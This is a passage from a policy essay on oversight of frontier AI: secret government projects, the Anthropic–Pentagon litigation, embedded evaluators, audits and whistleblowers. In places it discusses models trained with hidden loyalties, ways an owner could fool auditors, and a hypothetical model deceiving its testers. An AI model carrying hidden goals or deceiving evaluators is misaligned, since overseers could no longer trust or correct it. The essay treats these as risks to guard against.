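A month later the government won a separate case under another law, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the department could exclude Claude from its own supply chain. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions, but held that this law did not require a bad motive. The judges reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would change the model to prevent tasks the contract allowed. ETV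 Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether the decision was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because of national security. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

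On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The administration replied that the case raises no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

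### What the dispute says about the objection

The Pentagon has a serious case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that an army cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of technology the army depends on, though he says a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The objection supports part of the Pentagon's case, since Anthropic's executives are also a small group whom nobody elected.

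The case also supports Aschenbrenner's reply, because American institutions worked as he says they do. A company sued the president's administration, obtained the administration's internal records and won a ruling against its broadest penalties.

But the courts had evidence that they would lack in a secret project. Trump and Hegseth announced their reasons in public, and Lin used their words as evidence of retaliation. She also had the contract terms and the emails about them. An engineer who objected to a classified use of AI would find it much harder to bring such a case, and the public might never hear of it.

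Her ruling also came six months after the ban, about as long as the American lead in released models. Judges can issue temporary orders much faster, but in April the appeals court declined to block the designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed a limited financial loss to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". Judges would probably be at least as reluctant to intervene in a race to superintelligence.

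The dispute cannot test the fourth premise, because it did not involve AI that could replace an army and nobody attempted a coup. It does show that one company's refusal is a weak restraint when a competitor will sign. The legal power that the appeals court upheld will pass to every later defence secretary. Blog of the APA (2026) concludes that neither a government department nor a company should decide alone which safeguards apply, whichever administration is in office.

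### What else the executive has done

The government was also directly involved in the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which followed the Commerce Department's export order in June. Officials had a plausible reason and lifted the controls within weeks, so this was not a seizure of power. But the process matters more to the objection than the motive, because the department acted without first going to a judge. A government could use the same procedure against a company that had merely annoyed it, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

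The June executive order on testing models, with its classified threshold, is better evidence for the third premise. Its reviews are voluntary, which limits the danger for now.

The "Super Intelligence Force" announced in October is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because its stated job is outreach. It would be more worrying if it gained the power to decide which models companies may release or who may use them, especially if it did not have to explain those decisions to anyone outside the executive branch.

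## Checks on whoever holds the protected technology

A government that decides to guard frontier AI also has to decide how many developers to guard. One heavily protected project would offer spies fewer targets, but it would remove the rival companies that could expose its abuses or balance its power.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two arrangements. A single project could use the government's best security and would have fewer systems that could fail. It would also pool chips that competitors now divide among themselves. Doubling the compute of the best-equipped American developer adds ln(2) ÷ ln(12) = 0.28 years, or about three months, to the lead under the formula used earlier.

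That gain could easily disappear. China might merge its own developers in response, and if bureaucracy slowed the American project by 10%, it would lose the three months in less than three years. A merged project would also be a more valuable target and attract more determined spies, perhaps before its defences were ready. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, the rival that most merger plans are meant to counter.

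The effect on power is easier to predict. Competing companies employ people who could recognise a rigged model, and each company would gain from exposing a rival's. They also have to sell their models to keep up, which spreads the technology, while a monopoly could keep its best model to itself. A single project would also be closer to the White House than any one of several would be, because there is only one president. For these reasons Forethought thinks one project would probably do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear.

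This guess assumes that the government can secure several projects, and the authors say they are not experts on that. Money is probably not the obstacle, because Sella Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost a small part of what the largest American technology companies spend on infrastructure each year. Experienced counter-intelligence staff are harder to find.

Another argument for a single project is unrelated to spying. If one uncontrollable system could do irreversible harm, each additional developer increases the chance that someone builds it. A limit on training that applied to every developer would reduce that danger, but whoever set the limit would hold much of the power that separate projects were meant to divide.

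### Is a state-run project inevitable?

Some people support a merger because they expect one anyway and would rather design it well. They argue that training will become too expensive for several developers to sustain, that the first developer to automate AI research will leave the others behind, and that the government will step in for security reasons.

Forethought rejects all three arguments. Two projects can both cover their costs if total revenue is more than double the cost of training. The government can get involved through contracts, as it does with arms makers. It could also restrain a leader that pulled far ahead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of methods) as its best model. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, those models would be about 11 months behind the leader's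 best. China is only about nine months behind, so it would gain little by stealing one.

The history of earlier technologies mostly supports Forethought's view. Armies depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, but governments usually buy these from private firms and keep only the last steps of weapon-making secret. Nuclear weapons were an exception. AI fits the usual pattern if soldiers and spies have to add secret data and tools to a general model before it is much use to them. A model that can do AI research by itself is closer to nuclear weapons, because a thief needs only the model file and enough chips to run it.

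Several governments could also run one project together, which would give allies a say. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, but Forethought describes the work as unfinished and does not plan to continue it.

### What a government project might look like

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. They concluded that the Department of Energy was the most likely owner of a US superintelligence project, because it has experience with supercomputers, security and the control of nuclear materials. Most of the specialists they asked thought the government would run such a project badly day to day. The companies would therefore do the research, while officials supervised security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

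The Harrises borrow some safeguards from nuclear weapons, such as requiring several people to approve a major decision. They recognise that the comparison is limited because a missile officer has very few choices, while the user of a general AI system can ask it for almost anything, so someone would have to check the instructions it is given. They also want overseers to talk directly to researchers, who would have a duty to report problems. Dozens of people in companies and government had complained to the Harrises that company policy teams filter what officials hear.

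Their funding plan works against these safeguards. They recommend money that does not expire at the end of the year, so that budget disputes cannot freeze the project, and they acknowledge that this would take some power away from Congress. Refusing to renew funds is one of the few things Congress can do without the president's consent.

In a narrower design from Forethought, the central project would only train base models and test their safety. Private companies would adapt the models and sell access. More organisations would then have the technology, although the central project would still have each new model first.

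### Congress and the courts

Cleared members of Congress can review a project without seeing its weights or methods, so their oversight adds little risk of theft. Congress can restrain companies by passing laws and the executive by controlling its budget, but it depends on the executive for information. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, and lets him limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. An AI research project might not count as an intelligence activity, in which case this requirement would not cover it.

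Members of Congress who learn of an abuse may also be unable to warn the public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden said Americans would be stunned to learn how the government secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not explain what he meant. The public found out when Edward Snowden leaked documents two years later, a delay more than twice as long as the estimated American lead in AI.

Courts can give orders to the executive, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case. But they can act only if someone knows enough to sue, and the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret. Congress could set up a court of cleared judges, like the one that approves intelligence wiretaps, to rule quickly on disputed uses of AI. The wiretap court usually hears only the government's side, so the new court should have a lawyer to argue the other side.

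### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo markets itself as an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with roughly an employee's access, so it benefits from this argument. The argument is still sound for any model that a company uses before releasing it.

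Dario Amodei promised in September to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that in October the company began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

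OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six has four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The restriction on publishing guards against gossip, but it also gives OpenAI influence over evidence that Apollo may be unable to get elsewhere.

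Evaluators learn research methods, so each one is another person a spy might recruit. Evaluators do not need to be able to copy the weights.

A company could evade outside evaluators by giving them more documents than they can read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Clear written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would make such disputes easier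 to settle.

Another weakness is that an evaluator who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to go easy on it. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A levy on all developers, paid into an independent fund, would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate. Evaluators also have no authority over a government agency that uses the model.

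### Audits for hidden loyalties

These audits look for goals that someone has secretly trained into a model. Forethought's report on coups recommends giving auditors access to the model's internals, its training data and ideally the code that trained it. It cites an experiment in which a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden goal, while teams with access to the training data succeeded.

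This kind of audit exposes more of a company's methods than any other check. Auditors can limit the risk of leaks by working on the company's machines and taking nothing away. Just after training, the company can also compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. Several institutions can safely hold the fingerprint, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.

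A fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that someone planted in a model during training. An owner could also show auditors one model and use another, so someone has to check that the model in use has the same fingerprint as the one audited. The audits could restrain a president as well as a chief executive, but only if the law barred the armed forces from using unaudited models and the president could not choose the auditors.

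### Limits on use and shared access

Contracts and laws can forbid certain uses of AI, and models can be trained to refuse them. Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and wants no single person to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Publishing such rules doesn't help thieves. Enforcing them is harder, because a request that helps someone seize power can look like ordinary lobbying or defence planning. Reviewers may need months of logs to tell the difference, and a supplier may not have those logs, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

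Giving several branches and agencies access to a powerful tool would prevent any one group from having it alone. Forethought suggests different rules for different skills.

| Skill | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, under monitoring |
| AI research | Employees and auditors, so that they can detect planted loyalties |
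| Strategy | The public where possible, otherwise all political parties, auditors and foreign governments |

Each extra user could misuse the model or copy its answers, though a monitored connection would let them use it without receiving the weights. The owner might secretly give the other branches a weaker version, which evaluators could detect by testing both versions. Congress and the courts would also need their own technical staff to use their access.

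### Whistleblowers and public reports

Whistleblower protection restrains companies and officials by letting insiders report abuses without losing their jobs. Reporting through secure channels to people with security clearances keeps the security risk low. However, an employer can still find another excuse to dismiss a whistleblower, and an insider who takes classified information to a newspaper risks prison.

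Federal employees can report abuses to inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, but the president can remove these watchdogs too. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including those for the Defense Department and the Energy Department, where the Harrises would put their project. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

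Public reports of what models can do inform people without security clearance, such as hospital managers, and let voters judge both companies and officials. Spies can also use them to decide which model to steal. A company can defeat the purpose of these reports by choosing flattering tests or leaving out internal models. After officials disclosed in December that AI companies had found ways to break some encryption, the White House said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such assurances would be easier to trust if an independent evaluator were free to publish its own view.

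### Which checks exist in December 2026

Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. The Accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. CNA reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though she has an interest in the answer because her firm sells such assessments.

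States have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, report critical incidents and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also protects employees working on serious safety risks who report a danger to the authorities. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with similar aims, was still before Congress that month.

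| Check | Does it bind companies? | Does it bind the federal executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Only through agreements the companies chose to sign | No |
| White House Accord | No | No |
| Government tests before release | No | The president's order directs agencies, but he can change it |
| State laws on reports and audits | Yes | No |
| Congressional oversight and the courts | Yes | Yes, under older laws not written for AI |

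None of the new checks binds the president. States generally cannot regulate federal agencies, so a federal takeover could put the research beyond the state laws that now apply to it. The White House has separately proposed overriding state AI laws, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* listed that plan in July as not yet enacted.

The Super Intelligence Force does not fill the gap, because Trump appointed all four of its leaders. They are the director of national intelligence and senior officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

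### A model too dangerous to release

Suppose a company finishes a model that can find flaws in hospital and power systems faster than anyone can repair them, and can do much of the company's AI research. The company judges the model too dangerous to release.

Under maximum secrecy, the chief executive tells only 40 employees and the White House about a new model. Officials put the work under a government contract so that they can classify it. They may tell eight members of Congress, or nobody. Hospitals do not know that they should prepare for the model. The government's voluntary tests are meant for models about to be released, so they may never cover this one. The employees use the model to build its successor, and officials ask it to break into foreign networks. A researcher who suspects that it is deceiving its testers can tell her managers, but she risks prosecution if she tells the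 public.

If the company guards the weights but shares what it knows about the model, the model stays in the same building behind the same limit on outgoing data, and no more people can access the weights. Within days, the company tells its embedded evaluators, the intelligence committees and the agency that protects critical infrastructure about the model. The evaluators test the model on the company's machines and read the logs of its research work. The company tells software makers about the flaws in their own products but doesn't give them the model. Officials need a court order to use the model inside the United States and must notify the committees before using it abroad. The public learns what kind of danger the company found, and gets the details after the flaws are fixed.

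The researcher can now report her suspicion to the evaluators, who can publish a warning. The committees can hold hearings and oppose further funding, and a judge can stop an illegal use in the United States.

This arrangement weakens security. Suppose 60 more people know about the model and each has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. China might then learn that the model exists and try harder to steal it. If the same 60 people could copy the weights, the chance of losing the model itself would be about 45%, and by the earlier estimate that loss would erase eight months of a nine-month lead.

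The company could still avoid telling anyone about the danger by calling the model unfinished. Evaluators who can already see its training runs would make that much harder. Without them, California's emergency officials might be the first outsiders to hear of the danger, because SB 53 requires regular reports on internal models and no federal law clearly does.
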